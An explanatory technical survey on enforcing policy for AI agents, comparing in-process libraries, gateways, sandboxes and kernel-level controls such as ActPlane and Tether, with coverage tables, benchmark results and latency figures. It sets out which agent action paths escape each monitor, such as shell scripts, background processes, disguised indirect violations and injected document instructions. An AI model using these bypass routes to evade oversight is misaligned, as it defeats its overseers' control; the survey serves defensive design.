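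Some of the missing information can travel with the request, and the easiest part to restore is who is behind it. *AIP* (2026) points out that tokens in OAuth, the usual standard for delegated access, identify the final caller but do not record how authority passed from one agent to the next. Kumar and colleagues use an extension to OAuth that puts both the user and the agent into one signed token, and each further agent in the chain adds its name. The record can still get lost later in the request's path. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) notes that a database behind an MCP server normally receives only the server's identity, not which agent made the request or why.

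Kodathala ties each tool call to a message from a person. The user's software signs every message with a secret key, and each tool call must carry the identifier of the latest message that the gateway verified. In nine attack scenarios, rules about tool-call arguments stopped four attacks on their own and all nine when combined with the signed identity. The other five involved an outsider posing as the owner to use a tool the owner is allowed to use. Kodathala wrote simplified versions of the competing designs for this comparison, so it shows what the signature adds but doesn't measure how well the rival products work. The signature doesn't help when a malicious instruction arrives in a document that the rightful user asked the agent to read, because the resulting call carries that user's authority.

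Stating the purpose is harder, because the agent often has to state it. A "reason for refund" field is unreliable if the model fills it in after reading an attacker's email. PayPal lets platforms attach labels to a request, such as the name of a workflow, but the gateway uses them only to record who spent what, never to give the request more access.

A purpose is more useful to the gateway when another system confirms it. When the customer reports the broken espresso machine, the shop's help desk could issue a signed token with the order number, and the gateway could refuse any refund for a different order. That would stop the agent from paying the wrong customer, but the token wouldn't show whether the machine arrived broken, which is one reason the shop wants a person to approve the $620 refund.

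## The case for operating-system limits and layered checks

Commands run in the shop's shell can bypass both a library and a gateway. An approved command may run a script that the in-process check never examines, and that script can connect to outside hosts without using the gateway. Some engineers therefore put hard limits beneath the agent, in the operating system or the network, where they apply to every program the agent starts. They keep rules about amounts, customers and approvals in a library or gateway, because those rules need information that the lower layers lack.

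Microsoft recommends a version of this for its own toolkit. It describes the toolkit as application-layer middleware, not operating-system or hardware isolation, and advises companies to use it as one of four layers. The top layer filters the model's inputs and outputs. The second is the toolkit, which blocks unauthorized actions. The third is the application's own code, which checks business logic. The bottom layer uses containers, network policies and access management to stop attempts to escape.

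### What a sandbox can block

A sandbox is a restricted environment for running programs that a company does not fully trust. On Linux it usually combines several mechanisms. A container gives a program its own view of the machine's files, processes and network. A filter called seccomp limits which system calls (requests to the kernel) the program can make. AppArmor and Landlock restrict access to files and other resources.

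AppArmor and Landlock both use Linux Security Modules, a set of hooks inside the kernel. *Language Model Security Modules* (2026) explains how these work. Just before a program accesses an object such as a file, the kernel passes the details to a module, which allows or denies the access, and the kernel enforces the decision. A program can't skip the hook, because the hook is part of the kernel code that carries out the operation.

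Forced egress is a network configuration that blocks every outgoing connection except those through an approved gateway. Toyoda and colleagues distinguish between checking an action and preventing it. Forced egress prevents direct connections without evaluating them, so it blocks a script in the shop's shell from directly downloading even a harmless software update.

| Limit | What it blocks | What it can't judge |
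|---|---|---|
| Container | Access to files and processes outside the container | Misuse of anything inside it |
| seccomp | Whole kinds of system call | Why a program makes a permitted call |
| AppArmor, Landlock | Access to files outside the permitted paths | What a program does with data it may read |
| Forced egress | Connections that avoid the gateway | What a request through the gateway means |

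Forced egress, combined with a list of hosts at the gateway, can enforce the shop's rule on approved hosts, even for shell commands. None of these limits can enforce the $500 rule, because a request for $620 uses the same permitted connection as a request for $20.

Newer sandboxes made for agents go somewhat further. Nvidia's OpenShell combines limits on files with rules for network traffic, and Amazon's Strands Box also checks the history of an agent's actions. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes a rival system and argues that both products lose track of data as it moves. OpenShell checks each access separately. Strands Box puts no lasting labels on files, so its rules can follow data through only a fixed number of steps.

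### Labels that follow the data

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) built *ActPlane*, a policy engine that gives the kernel enough history to enforce more than fixed limits. They first studied the instruction files that developers write for coding agents in 64 popular software projects, and found 1,361 rules. Of these, 29% concerned a single operation, such as running a command or opening a file, and 16% depended on the order of operations or the origin of data, such as "run tests before committing". ActPlane aims to enforce these two groups. The rest concerned the contents of files (38%) or matters such as tone and reasoning (17%).

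A rule in ActPlane names a source, an operation and an effect. It can also state what must have happened first, and a reason to give the model. This one stops an agent from committing code until the tests have passed:

```
kill exec "git" "commit" unless after exec "go" "test" exits 0
```

A compiler turns the rules into compact tables, and an eBPF program attached to kernel hooks applies them when a process starts another program, opens a file or makes a connection.

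The engine tracks data by attaching labels to processes, files and network endpoints. Suppose the shop labels its customer records, and the agent runs a script that reads one. The script's process then carries the label and passes it to any process it starts and any file it writes. A program that later reads the file gets the label too. If any labeled process tries to connect to an outside host, a rule can block the connection. The engine never inspects the data, so compressing or rewording a record doesn't remove the label.

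Labels stay on by default, which could be awkward for an agent that reads customer records all day. If the harness read a record directly, a strict rule could block the harness from using an outside vendor's model. Zheng and colleagues suggest moving work to a fresh process without the old labels.

A rule can have one of three effects. `block` refuses an operation before it happens, and the agent can then try something else. `kill` ends the process after the operation, which prevents a compromised program from trying another method but may be too late if the operation is irreversible. `notify` only sends the model a message.

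A privileged process loads the company's rules before the agent starts. The agent can't weaken these rules, but it can add stricter ones for itself and its sub-agents. This is useful because about three-quarters of the rules that leave some trace in the system depend on the project or the task. For example, "run the tests" means a different command in each project, and the agent is well placed to find the right one. But a compromised agent could write useless rules for itself, so only the rules loaded in advance provide security.

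### How well ActPlane worked

Zheng and colleagues tested 38 rules taken from 15 projects. For each rule, a model wrote two action sequences that followed it and three that broke it. One violation used a direct tool call, another used a script, and the third hid the forbidden operation behind something that looked harmless. The researchers replayed each sequence, let an agent continue for up to five more steps, and had a language model judge the outcome.

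| Control | Violations corrected (of 114) | Compliant runs wrongly interrupted (of 76) | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model that judges each tool call | 44 | 28 | 48.4% |
| Pattern matching on tool calls | 38 | 28 | 45.3% |
| FIDES, which labels data at the tool-call level | 41 | 24 | 48.9% |
| ActPlane without explanations | 27 | 1 | 53.7% |
| ActPlane | 86 | 18 | 75.8% |

The three controls at the tool-call level did about as well as ActPlane on direct violations but caught almost none of the indirect ones. This is good evidence for putting some limits beneath the agent. But the size of the gap depends on the mix of cases, and two-thirds of the violations in this test were indirect by design. An agent that mostly uses ordinary tools would benefit less.

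The explanations mattered as much as the kernel hooks. ActPlane detected about three-quarters of the violations with or without explanations. When it gave the model a reason, the agent went on to comply in 97.7% of the detected cases, compared with 31.4% when the model received only a generic refusal. Explanations may also do harm when a rule is wrong, because a model that acts on the stated reason may abandon legitimate work. Wrongful interruptions rose from 1 to 18 with explanations, and 17 of the 18 came from rules that were too broad.

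A second test used 361 workplace tasks that tempt an agent to do something unsafe. Without ActPlane, the agent behaved unsafely in 106 of them, and ActPlane stopped 78 of those cases (74%). It also intervened in 16% of the tasks that had been safe without it. The cases it missed included harmful messages, harmful file contents and changes inside a remote service. The shop's refund is also a change inside a remote service, since the payment happens on the refund server.

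With 32 rules loaded, ActPlane slowed a replayed agent session by 1.9% and a Linux kernel build by 6.5%. With 100 rules, the slowdown stayed below 8.4%. The agent session slowed less because an agent spends much of its time waiting for the model. No rule fired in any of these runs, so the measurements exclude the overhead of handling a violation.

ActPlane also covers only the events it has hooks for, and Toyoda and colleagues warn that a kernel control can therefore cover less than its position in the kernel allows.

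### Running a command before accepting it

ActPlane checks each operation as it happens. Tether, built by Sistla and colleagues, first runs the agent's command in a disposable layer over the file system and records its system calls to work out what it did. If the policy allows everything the command did, Tether makes the file changes permanent. Otherwise, it discards them. A local proxy holds each network request until Tether has checked what the command has done so far.

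Suppose the shop's agent uploads a delivery report to a courier's website. Tether allows this because the report is public. The agent then copies customer records into the report. Tether allows this too, but now labels the report as sensitive. When the agent runs the same upload command again, Tether refuses it. A check that read only the text of the command would treat the two uploads alike.

The policy in the experiments ranks information as Public < Internal < Sensitive < Secret. Let σ(f) be the label of file f, let T be the label of what the agent has read into its conversation, and let a ⊔ b mean the higher of two labels. Leaving aside the label of the destination folder, the main steps are:

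- Reading f into the conversation changes T to T ⊔ σ(f).
- Copying f to g changes σ(g) to σ(f) and leaves T alone, because the contents never reach the model.
- Uploading f changes no labels. A typical rule allows it only if T ⊔ σ(f) is Public or the destination is on an approved list.

System calls don't show which bytes went where, so if a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether assumes data moved between them. This avoids missing a leak but causes false alarms, for example when a broad text search happens to open a secret file.

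Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks in which coding agents do ordinary work, sometimes with a harmful side task. They compared Tether with Auto Mode, a feature of Claude Code in which a second model reviews each command:

| Monitor | Harmful runs blocked | Legitimate runs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 of 344 (100%) | 74 of 1,590 (4.7%) |
| Auto Mode with its default rules | 315 of 344 (91.6%) | 155 of 1,590 (9.7%) |
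| Auto Mode with Tether's policy | 307 of 344 (89.2%) | 55 of 1,590 (3.5%) |

The 100% applies only to runs in which Tether could trace and interpret every action. The researchers left out runs with background processes or database queries, for instance, although Tether can block such operations outright. Of the excluded runs they could replay, 28.2% on one benchmark and 22.1% on the other required judging content, such as whether a permitted code change was malicious, which no formal monitor can do. The researchers also refined their policy by testing it on benchmark runs, so the policy would probably make more mistakes on unfamiliar work.

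### What Tether's proofs cover

Sistla and colleagues wrote Tether's policy language in Lean 4, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. They proved some general properties, including that adding a permissive rule cannot override an existing refusal. They also proved seven statements about the policy they used in their experiments. One is that if an agent starts without secret data, no sequence of allowed actions, however long, can bring data labelled secret into its conversation.

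These proofs concern abstract actions such as "read", "copy" and "upload". They do not show that Tether correctly translates a command's system calls into those actions. If the translation misses a copy, the policy can allow a leak even though every proof is valid.

The researchers checked the translation by running randomly generated tests and by having a model attack the monitor. The model's success rate fell from 40% to 0% over three versions as they fixed gaps such as the handling of hard links, which give one file several names. This is useful evidence, but as Anderson warned about tiger teams, a failed attack does not show that a system is secure. Tether's security also depends on the kernel, the tracing tool, the file-system layer and the proxy. Its rules come close to meeting the reference monitor's third requirement, but the mechanism as a whole does not.

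### Why Errico treats the kernel as a backstop

Errico argues for layers by comparing four ways to build a control. The ratings are his own judgements, not measurements:

| Architecture | Resistance to bypass | Information about the session |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | High | Limited |
| Library in the agent | Medium | Full |
| Kernel | Very high | None |
| Vendor integration | Depends on the vendor | Depends on the vendor |

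Each rating depends on a different assumption about trust. The gateway is rated "high" on the assumption that the network sends all tool traffic through it. The library relies on every tool call passing through its hook, so a bug or a forgotten tool can leave some calls unchecked. An agent can escape the kernel's control only through a flaw in the kernel or a process outside the monitored environment. With vendor integration, the customer writes the policy but has to trust the vendor to consult it before every action.

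Errico then divides actions by the information needed to judge them. Forbidden actions, such as deleting the production database, are wrong in any context. The others depend on context in one of three ways:

- **Context-dependent deny.** The rules permit the action, but the session makes it suspicious, as when an email to a partner firm follows a query of customer data.
- **Context-dependent allow.** The rules refuse the action by default, but the user's request justifies it. Deleting records is reasonable if the user asked the agent to remove their own test data.
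- **Context-dependent defer.** The control lacks the information to decide, so it suspends the action. If the information never arrives, the control refuses.

A kernel-level control can enforce many prohibitions as fixed rules about files, programs and network addresses. It has no access to the user's request or the conversation, so it can't reliably judge the other three kinds. Errico therefore calls it a backstop, a last layer that stops known dangers when the main control fails. He does not let vendors claim compliance with his specification through kernel monitoring alone. For agents that a company hosts itself, he suggests a library as the main control, a gateway for tools that use a protocol such as MCP, and a kernel-level control beneath both.

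ActPlane, which came later, suggests that Errico slightly underrates the kernel. He holds that a kernel-level control must combine its events with information from the application to tell whether an agent is sending data out after reading a sensitive file, but ActPlane's labels can detect many such cases without that information. They still can't show whether a user asked for a deletion, so his main argument stands. *ContractWarden* (2026) gives the kernel a similarly limited role. Its design protects a small set of assets under limits that a person has authorized, and treats richer policy engines in the agent's runtime as a complement.

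### What the layers cost

When two layers each have their own version of the same rule, the versions can stop matching. Suppose the shop moves its customer records to a new folder and a developer updates the library's rule but forgets the kernel's. The kernel then protects an empty folder, and the mistake may go unnoticed until the library fails as well.

Keeping the lower rules few and stable can reduce this risk. With forced egress, the network needs only the gateway's address, so the list of approved hosts can stay in one place. *AgentKernel* (2026) describes a more automatic method. Before each tool call, a privileged program works out which files and network addresses the call may use. It then installs that list in the kernel, where it also applies to any process the tool starts. No one has to maintain the second list by hand, but a mistake in the calculation would affect every call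 that relies on it.

The single policy engine that Errico recommends also helps with shared facts, such as who may use which tool, but someone still has to translate a rule about customers into one about files and connections. That translation can go wrong even when the engine enforces each rule exactly as written, as the overly broad rules in ActPlane's test show.

Layers also make refusals harder to explain. If a script fails with "permission denied", a developer may have to check the container, the kernel rules, the gateway and the library to find out why. ActPlane attaches a reason to each rule, but the kernel can't send that reason to the model directly, so a hook in the harness has to pass it on. If the hook fails, the limit still applies, but the model doesn't get the reason. Detailed refusals can also help attackers. Toyoda and colleagues cite an attack called causality laundering,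 which extracts information from refusals.

More layers also mean more work. Tether's experimental policy has 24 rules, along with lists of exceptions and labels for each task. Sistla and colleagues note that practical policies for SELinux, an older Linux access-control system, took the security community about five years to develop. They used a language model to help write theirs. Zheng and colleagues estimate that translating a rule costs about 3 cents with a model and roughly $11 with an engineer. Neither figure includes the cost of dealing with a bad rule in production.

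False alarms may be the larger drawback. If one agent run in 1,000 were an attack, a monitor with Tether's error rate would block about 47 legitimate runs for every attack it stopped. Sistla and colleagues suggest that the monitor could ask a person instead of refusing. But Errico warns that people who receive too many requests start approving them without much thought.

Some companies can't install every layer. These kernel-level controls need Linux and access to the host machine, which a managed hosting service may not provide. Microsoft says its full toolkit may be excessive for simple uses and lets companies install the parts separately. The shop could start with a container, forced egress and a check on refunds, and add rules about individual shell commands only if the agent needs a shell.

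## How much delay each placement adds

In-process checks are faster than gateway checks, but for most agents the difference is too small to decide where a check should run. A model takes seconds to choose each step, while a check based on fixed rules usually takes a few microseconds to a few tens of milliseconds. The exceptions are mostly voice agents, programs that call tools thousands of times in a row, and checks that themselves use a language model.

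### Where the time goes

The delay that a check adds to the $620 refund can have six parts, and each placement pays for a different set of them:

| Part of the delay | Library with its own engine | Gateway | Kernel-level control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interception (catching the call) | A function call | A proxy receives the request | A hook on each file, process or network event |
| Serialization (turning the call into bytes and back) | None | Yes | None |
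| Network trip | None | Yes, though a sidecar's trip stays on the machine | None |
| Policy evaluation (comparing the call with the rules) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Identity check (verifying who is behind the call) | Often once per session | Usually on every request | Uses the identity of the process |
| State lookup (fetching facts such as today's refund total) | If the rule needs it | If the rule needs it | Reads labels in the kernel |

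A library that queries a remote engine also adds the delay of serialization and a network trip. Checking the shop's $10,000 daily limit requires a trip to a shared store wherever the check runs. The refund request has to cross the network anyway, so a gateway adds only one more stop. The file tool doesn't use the network, so a gateway adds a full network trip to each call.

Evaluating the policy is often the fastest part of enforcing a control. *Securing the Agent* (2026) describes a system that controls access to company documents and adds about 19 ms to each search. Of that, the trip to an authorization server takes 14 ms, a database lookup takes 5 ms, and evaluating the policy takes less than 1 ms. Uppala timed 1,000 requests for the list of tools in the MCP proxy that hides tools from the model, and found a similar pattern. In the table, p50 is the delay that half of the requests did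 not exceed, and p99 is the delay that 99 in 100 did not exceed.

| Stage | p50 | p99 |
|---|---|---|
| Verify the agent's token | 0.047 ms | 0.086 ms |
| Look up what its role permits | 0.002 ms | 0.004 ms |
| Query the database of tools | 1.385 ms | 4.282 ms |
| Filter the results a second time | 0.050 ms | 0.092 ms |
| Serialize the reply | 0.033 ms | 0.067 ms |
| Total inside the proxy | 1.523 ms | 4.426 ms |
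| Total for the client | 2.781 ms | 6.074 ms |

The database query accounts for about 90% of the median time inside the proxy. Caching the list of permitted tools could remove most of that time, which would help more than speeding up the rules or the token check.

Policy evaluation can take longer. In *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (2026), a control layer tested on 10,000 simulated requests added a median of 12.4 ms, and Open Policy Agent accounted for 6.8 ms of it.

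### What the published figures measure

Microsoft's claim of under 0.1 ms refers to policy evaluation inside the agent's process. In Microsoft's *Governance Overhead Benchmark* (2026), checking an action against the rules took a median of 0.009 ms. Adding trust scores, privilege checks and an audit record raised the median to 0.069 ms and the p99 to 0.416 ms, so some actions take longer than 0.1 ms even inside one process. Having more rules added little delay, as evaluation took 0.005 ms with one rule and 0.019 ms with 100.

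Creating the audit record took 68% of the full stack's time, even though the benchmark wrote nothing to disk or a network. Saving a lasting record takes longer. In the product that *Persona-Execution Separation* (2026) describes, writing an audit entry to a database took a median of 6.34 ms. If the shop waits for such a write before each refund, an in-process check can be as slow as a gateway.

When agents on different machines send each other messages, Microsoft expects a delay of 5 to 50 ms per governed message. Verifying a signature takes 1 to 3 ms, looking up a trust score takes less than 1 ms, and the network takes 1 to 10 ms. These add up to about 14 ms at most. The upper end of the range seems to come from the first message between two agents, which also requires a handshake of 10 to 50 ms.

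PayPal's model gateway added a median delay of 4 ms and a p99 of 11 ms at 2,257 requests a second. Sasidharan and colleagues measured the time from the start of a request to the start of the model's response, then subtracted the model's own time. Doubling the load from about 1,100 requests a second did not change the result, which suggests that requests were not waiting in a queue. They did not test higher loads.

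The test probably understates the delay the gateway adds in everyday use. A synthetic model answered every request after a fixed 110 ms, and the program that generated the traffic ran in the same cluster as the gateway. All the simulated users shared one credential, so the gateway could authenticate them from its cache. The measurement also excludes processing the response body, such as translating a streamed answer. The test did not cover PayPal's MCP Hub, which handles tool calls.

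*Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) reports the smallest delay, for a broker that authorizes agents' tool calls. Each authorization took about 2.6 microseconds on a laptop, and exchanging a token for one with narrower scope took 5.4. These times cover only the computation, and a request that had to reach the broker over a network would take far longer.

Crossing from one process to another can be quick, however. *PolicyService CheckAction RPC*, AI Agent Assembly's benchmark of its own policy service, reports a median of 0.144 ms and a p99 of 0.803 ms for checks over an open connection at 1,000 requests a second. Times that short suggest that both programs ran on the same machine or very close together. A sidecar that does little else could therefore add well under a millisecond.

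### Why a ranking would mislead

These figures can't be ranked by size because they don't all measure the same work. Kodathala reports that his gateway makes a decision in 0.006 to 0.030 ms, less time than Microsoft's full in-process stack takes, but he timed only the work inside the gateway. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) reports a median of 53 ms for a system that intercepts each tool call before it runs, and Kodathala attributes that time to a lookup in a cloud registry. If the shop's library had to query an engine that slow, every decision would take longer than a trip through PayPal's gateway.

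The systems also do different jobs. PayPal's gateway authenticates the caller, finds the model and attaches a credential, while Microsoft's fastest figure covers only checking the rules. Uppala timed requests for a list of tools, not the check on each call, and a harness may request that list only once per session.

Timing every component accurately can still miss much of the total delay. In *Specifying AI-SDLC Processes* (2026), each policy operation took less than 0.05 ms, and the two kinds of disk write took 0.127 and 0.672 ms. But when stand-ins replaced all model calls, a complete governed task took 33.3 ms longer than an ungoverned one.

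None of these studies made a fair comparison, which would run the same engine with the same rules in a library, a sidecar and a shared gateway, on the same hardware and under the same load. Their figures can show roughly how large each kind of delay is, but not which product is faster.

### A run with 80 calls

Suppose the shop's agent handles a complicated complaint with 40 model calls, each lasting 3 seconds, and 40 tool calls. Three seconds is a reasonable estimate. Chen, Hu and Wang (2026), in *SAFETY SENTRY*, measured 3.75 seconds per step for an agent that used GPT-5.5. The model time alone is

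40 × 3 s = 120 s

An in-process check on each tool call, at 0.1 ms, adds

40 × 0.1 ms = 4 ms

A gateway on both model and tool traffic, at PayPal's median of 4 ms, adds

80 × 4 ms = 320 ms

This makes the gateway 80 times slower than the in-process check, but it lengthens the run by less than 0.3%. Half of the gateway's 320 ms comes from checking model traffic, so checking only the 40 tool calls would add 160 ms. The estimate assumes that a tool gateway is as fast as PayPal's model gateway. It also uses the median delay for every call, so the real total would probably be somewhat higher, because slow calls exceed the median by more than fast calls fall below it. Even if all 80 calls took the p99 of 11 ms, the total would be 880 ms.

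A slow call is rare, but a run that contains one is not. Each call has a 99% chance of staying within the p99, so if the calls are independent, the chance that at least one of the 80 exceeds it is

1 − 0.99^80 ≈ 55%

Slow calls often happen close together, for example when a gateway is overloaded. Fewer runs would then have a slow call, but the affected runs would have several.

With a p99 of 11 ms, the slowest 1% of calls could take 15 ms, which is harmless, or 10 seconds, which is not. In AI Agent Assembly's test, the slowest of 60,000 requests took 10.89 ms, about 14 times that test's p99. The shop should look at the slowest calls as well as the median, and set a time limit after which the enforcement point stops waiting. For refunds, the enforcement point should refuse the call when it reaches that limit.

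### Where milliseconds matter

Voice agents have the least time to spare. People usually leave only a couple of hundred milliseconds between turns in a conversation, according to *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026). Voice agents are already slower than that. *AVTR-1* (2026) uses a reference budget of 1,090 ms per response, and *EVA-Bench* (2026) counts a response as late after 2.75 seconds, or 4 seconds if the agent used a tool.

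If a caller asks the shop for a refund, the agent might need two model calls and one tool call before it answers. Three trips through a gateway at 4 ms each would add about 12 ms, which the caller would not notice, but three checks of 190 ms each would add more than half a second. The 4 ms figure does not apply to voice calls, because PayPal's gateway handles them differently from text, keeping one connection open for the whole call and forwarding the audio as it arrives.

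When a model streams its answer, a gateway may have to check thousands of small chunks. If it checks them one at a time, the delays add up only when each check takes longer than the gap between chunks. For example, if the model sends a chunk every 10 ms and each check takes 4 ms, the answer finishes only 4 ms late. If each check takes 15 ms, the gateway falls 5 ms further behind with each chunk, and an answer of 2,000 chunks finishes about 10 seconds late. Waiting for the complete answer before checking it is often worse for the reader, who sees nothing until the model has finished. The wait matters less for tool calls, since the harness normally can't run one until all its arguments have arrived.

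The difference between 0.1 ms and 4 ms also matters when a program calls fast local tools in a loop, with no model call in between. If the shop's agent wrote a script that used the file tool to read 5,000 case notes, in-process checks would add half a second and a gateway would add 20 seconds. Limits can be even tighter for robots, whose control loops typically allow less than 10 ms, according to Microsoft. Microsoft says this is enough for its policy evaluation but may not be enough for identity, trust and audit checks as well.

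For most local tools, the way the harness starts them affects delay more than the gateway does. *Cartograph* (2026) reports that a gateway added about 5 ms to a call over stdio, while starting the tool server took about 400 ms and the opening MCP exchange took another 250 ms. Keeping the server running between calls would save far more time than removing the gateway.

Small delays also add up when a request passes through several gateways. If each of the 80 calls went through three gateways, the median total would rise from 320 ms to about 960 ms, and the chance of at least one delay above the p99 would rise from 55% to 91%. Each gateway may also repeat the identity check. If a gateway passes on a signed token, the next one can verify it without another trip to the authorization server.

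### When the check is itself a model

Fixed rules can check a refund against a $500 limit, but they can't reliably tell whether an email contains a disguised customer record. Companies often use a classifier or a second language model for that, and running it can take much longer than reaching it over the network.

Dantuluri and Sundi report that a basic inspection before a call takes about 2 ms in the gateway their company, VotalAI, sells, while a full check by the gateway's guardrail model takes about 190 ms. Moving the model closer to the agent would leave most of that delay. In *Governed MCP* (2026), the check runs inside the operating system and needs no network trip, but each governed call still takes about 358 ms because a language model has to evaluate it.

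The delay depends a lot on how much text the checking model writes. Chen and colleagues compared two guard models on the same graphics processor. Llama Guard 3, which writes little more than a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe", took 0.15 seconds per step. Their own model took 1.57 seconds because it also writes a reason and, when unsure, a question for a person. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports a similar gap: 0.067 seconds for a model that answers directly and 0.664 seconds for one that reasons first.

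*StepGuard* (2026) describes another guard model for agents, which takes about 0.6 seconds per check. The table applies these times to the 40 tool calls in the shop's run. The tests used different hardware, so only the large differences are meaningful.

| Check | Time per tool call | Added to 40 tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's rules, in the process | 0.1 ms | 0.004 s |
| PayPal's gateway, median | 4 ms | 0.16 s |
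| Llama Guard 3, as Chen and colleagues measured it | 150 ms | 6 s |
| VotalAI's guardrail model | 190 ms | 7.6 s |
| *Governed MCP* | 358 ms | 14 s |
| *StepGuard* | 600 ms | 24 s |
| Chen and colleagues' guard model | 1,570 ms | 63 s |

The slowest of these would add more than half as much time as the agent's own model calls. The guard model in *Protect* (2025) is faster, labeling text in a median of 65 ms. It sends its explanation afterwards, so the gateway can act on the label without waiting. But small classifiers can still have slow outliers. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) reports a median of 41 ms for one, but a p99 of 326 ms.

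The shop can avoid much of this delay by using a model only for checks where fixed rules aren't enough. Enforcing the refund limit and the list of approved hosts doesn't require a model, but checking outgoing emails might. The shop could also check a customer's message while the main model generates its reply, as long as the harness waits for the result before it runs any tool.

Refusals can add more delay than the checks themselves. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, describe a policy engine from Google whose fixed rules take less than 1 ms per step, plus about 15 to 45 ms for interception and logging in one of its two benchmarks. When the engine blocks an action, the agent has to run its model again to propose another, which takes 4.4 to 10.7 seconds on average. A single mistaken refusal can add as much delay as 1,000 passes through PayPal's gateway.

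Sapien also uses a language model to write a new policy for each task. On the longer benchmark, this took an average of 148 seconds and was the main reason tasks took 679 seconds instead of 548, even though the policies often helped the agent finish in fewer steps. A general-purpose assistant may need rules tailored to each request, but the shop's three rules are the same for every customer, so an engineer can write them in advance and customers don't have to wait for a model to write them.

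## Which actions each placement can see

The first requirement of a reference monitor is that it checks every action before the action reaches its target. No placement does this for every kind of action an agent can take. A gateway checks few kinds of action but can read each request in full, while a check in the kernel covers almost every kind but can read little beyond file paths and network addresses.

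The most systematic evidence comes from Toyoda and colleagues, who built guardscope to measure which actions each placement can see. They list 15 paths from a model's decision to its effect and eight designs for placing a control, then work out whether each design checks each path. They also run real controls and compare the controls' logs with activity observed in the kernel, because an action that bypasses a control doesn't appear in that control's log.

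### Fifteen paths to an effect

The paths fall into nine families:

| Family | Paths | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the harness | 2 | A tool is a function in the harness's own process. It either works only in memory or uses files and connections directly |
| Started programs | 2 | The harness starts a program, which either finishes during the tool call or keeps running afterwards |
| Direct connections | 2 | The harness or a program it started contacts another machine, or a helper program on the same machine |
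| Remote tool server | 1 | The harness sends a tool call over HTTP |
| Local tool server | 2 | The harness sends a tool call over stdio or another local channel |
| Nested call | 1 | A tool's own code calls another tool server |
| Delegation | 1 | The agent hands work to a sub-agent |
| Deferred work | 1 | The harness gives a job to a scheduler or similar service, which runs it later |
| No tool call | 3 | The harness acts directly on the model's text, asks a server for something other than a tool, or receives a request from a server |

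The shop's agent sends refunds to a remote tool server and case notes through a local one, so each of those tools uses one path. The shell gives the agent several paths, because a command can start other programs, connect to the network and schedule later work.

A check on tool calls does not cover actions taken without a tool call or after the call has ended. Aider, a coding assistant, turns parts of the model's ordinary reply into file changes, so there is no tool call to check. A background process starts with a tool call, but it keeps running after the harness approves the command, and the harness does not check its later operations.

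### Coverage on paper

Toyoda and colleagues call a path "checked" if it crosses an enforcement point and "prevented" if something outside the policy blocks it. If neither happens, the control is bypassed. Some results depend on how a company sets up its system. For example, a harness check covers a sub-agent that shares the harness, but it may not cover one that runs separately.

Counting the results for each design gives these totals:

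| Design | Checked | Prevented | Depends on setup | Bypassed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway for HTTP tool calls | 1 | 0 | 3 | 11 |
| The same gateway with forced egress | 1 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| Forced egress and a gateway that also carries local tool calls | 3 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| Harness checks, with or without a gateway | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| In-process policy engine | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Kernel | 13 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

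The eighth design has no control. Forced egress blocks direct connections without evaluating them, so that path counts as prevented, not checked. The harness and in-process designs check the same five paths: functions that work only in memory, programs started by a tool call, and tool calls over HTTP, stdio and other local channels. The kernel position misses only the in-memory functions, which cause no event in the operating system. Whether it covers deferred work depends on which events the control monitors.

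These totals are a poor measure of how safe a particular agent is, because they give every path equal weight, and an agent may use one path constantly and never use another. If the shop's agent had only the refund tool, a plain gateway would check every tool call it made, despite covering one path in 15. The totals also overstate how much a control at the kernel position can check. An HTTP tool call counts as checked there if the control can act on the connection, even though it can't read the refund amount.

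Toyoda and colleagues also classified existing products by design. Gateways were the largest group, and ActPlane was the only policy engine they found that enforces its rules from the kernel. Most companies that buy a control are therefore likely to get one that can see fewer of an agent's actions.

### What happened in the runs

To test these results, Toyoda and colleagues ran all eight designs with a harness called Pi, and repeated the plain gateway test with OpenClaw. The gateway was a module from Microsoft's toolkit, the harness and in-process controls were Pi's own permission checks and policy engine, and the kernel control was ActPlane. A separate sensor recorded kernel events in every run.

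A test program, rather than a model, replayed the same 15 actions in each run, so differences between runs came from the controls. Seven actions were tool calls over HTTP or stdio. The other eight wrote files, started processes, opened network connections or accessed credentials without a tool call. Before each run, the program tried a forbidden action and continued only after the control refused it, because a control that was still starting up could have looked like one that had been bypassed. When a control reported a refusal, the researchers also checked the kernel record to confirm that the action had not happened.

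| Design | Checked | Prevented | Took effect unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced egress and a gateway for HTTP and local tool calls | 7 | 2 | 6 |
| Harness checks | 7 | 0 | 8 |
| Harness checks plus a gateway | 7 | 0 | 8 |
| In-process policy engine | 7 | 0 | 8 |
| Kernel (ActPlane) | 7 | 0 | 8 |

The designs above the kernel all checked the seven tool calls. Adding a gateway to the harness checks gave the policy more information about some of those calls but didn't bring any of the eight direct actions under control. ActPlane checked seven of those eight and killed one process that broke its rules. It missed every tool call and one network message of a type it doesn't monitor.

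The harness checks and ActPlane therefore complement each other well on this set of actions. Together they would have checked 14 of the 15, and forced egress prevented the remaining one in a separate run. Toyoda and colleagues did not run all three together, so this total only combines their results, but it supports using layers better than any single result does.

The plain gateway gave identical results with both harnesses. Several designs also gave the same results on two types of processor, which suggests that the outcomes come from the placement rather than a quirk of one machine.

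### How far the measurements support the table

The 15 actions exercise only four of the 15 paths: HTTP tool calls, stdio tool calls, direct operations by the harness, and direct network connections. The results for the other 11 paths, including every result that depends on setup, are based only on reasoning.

The choice of actions also affects how the designs compare. In principle, harness checks cover more paths than the gateway with forced egress, but in the runs they left eight actions unchecked and the gateway left six. The test didn't include in-memory functions or commands run through a tool call, where harness checks have the advantage.

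One result seems to contradict the table. Toyoda and colleagues expect harness checks to cover programs that a tool call starts, yet every process started in the runs went unchecked. Code in the harness probably started those processes without a tool call. That would fit the list of four paths, but it would also mean that no run tested the more common case of an agent using its shell tool.

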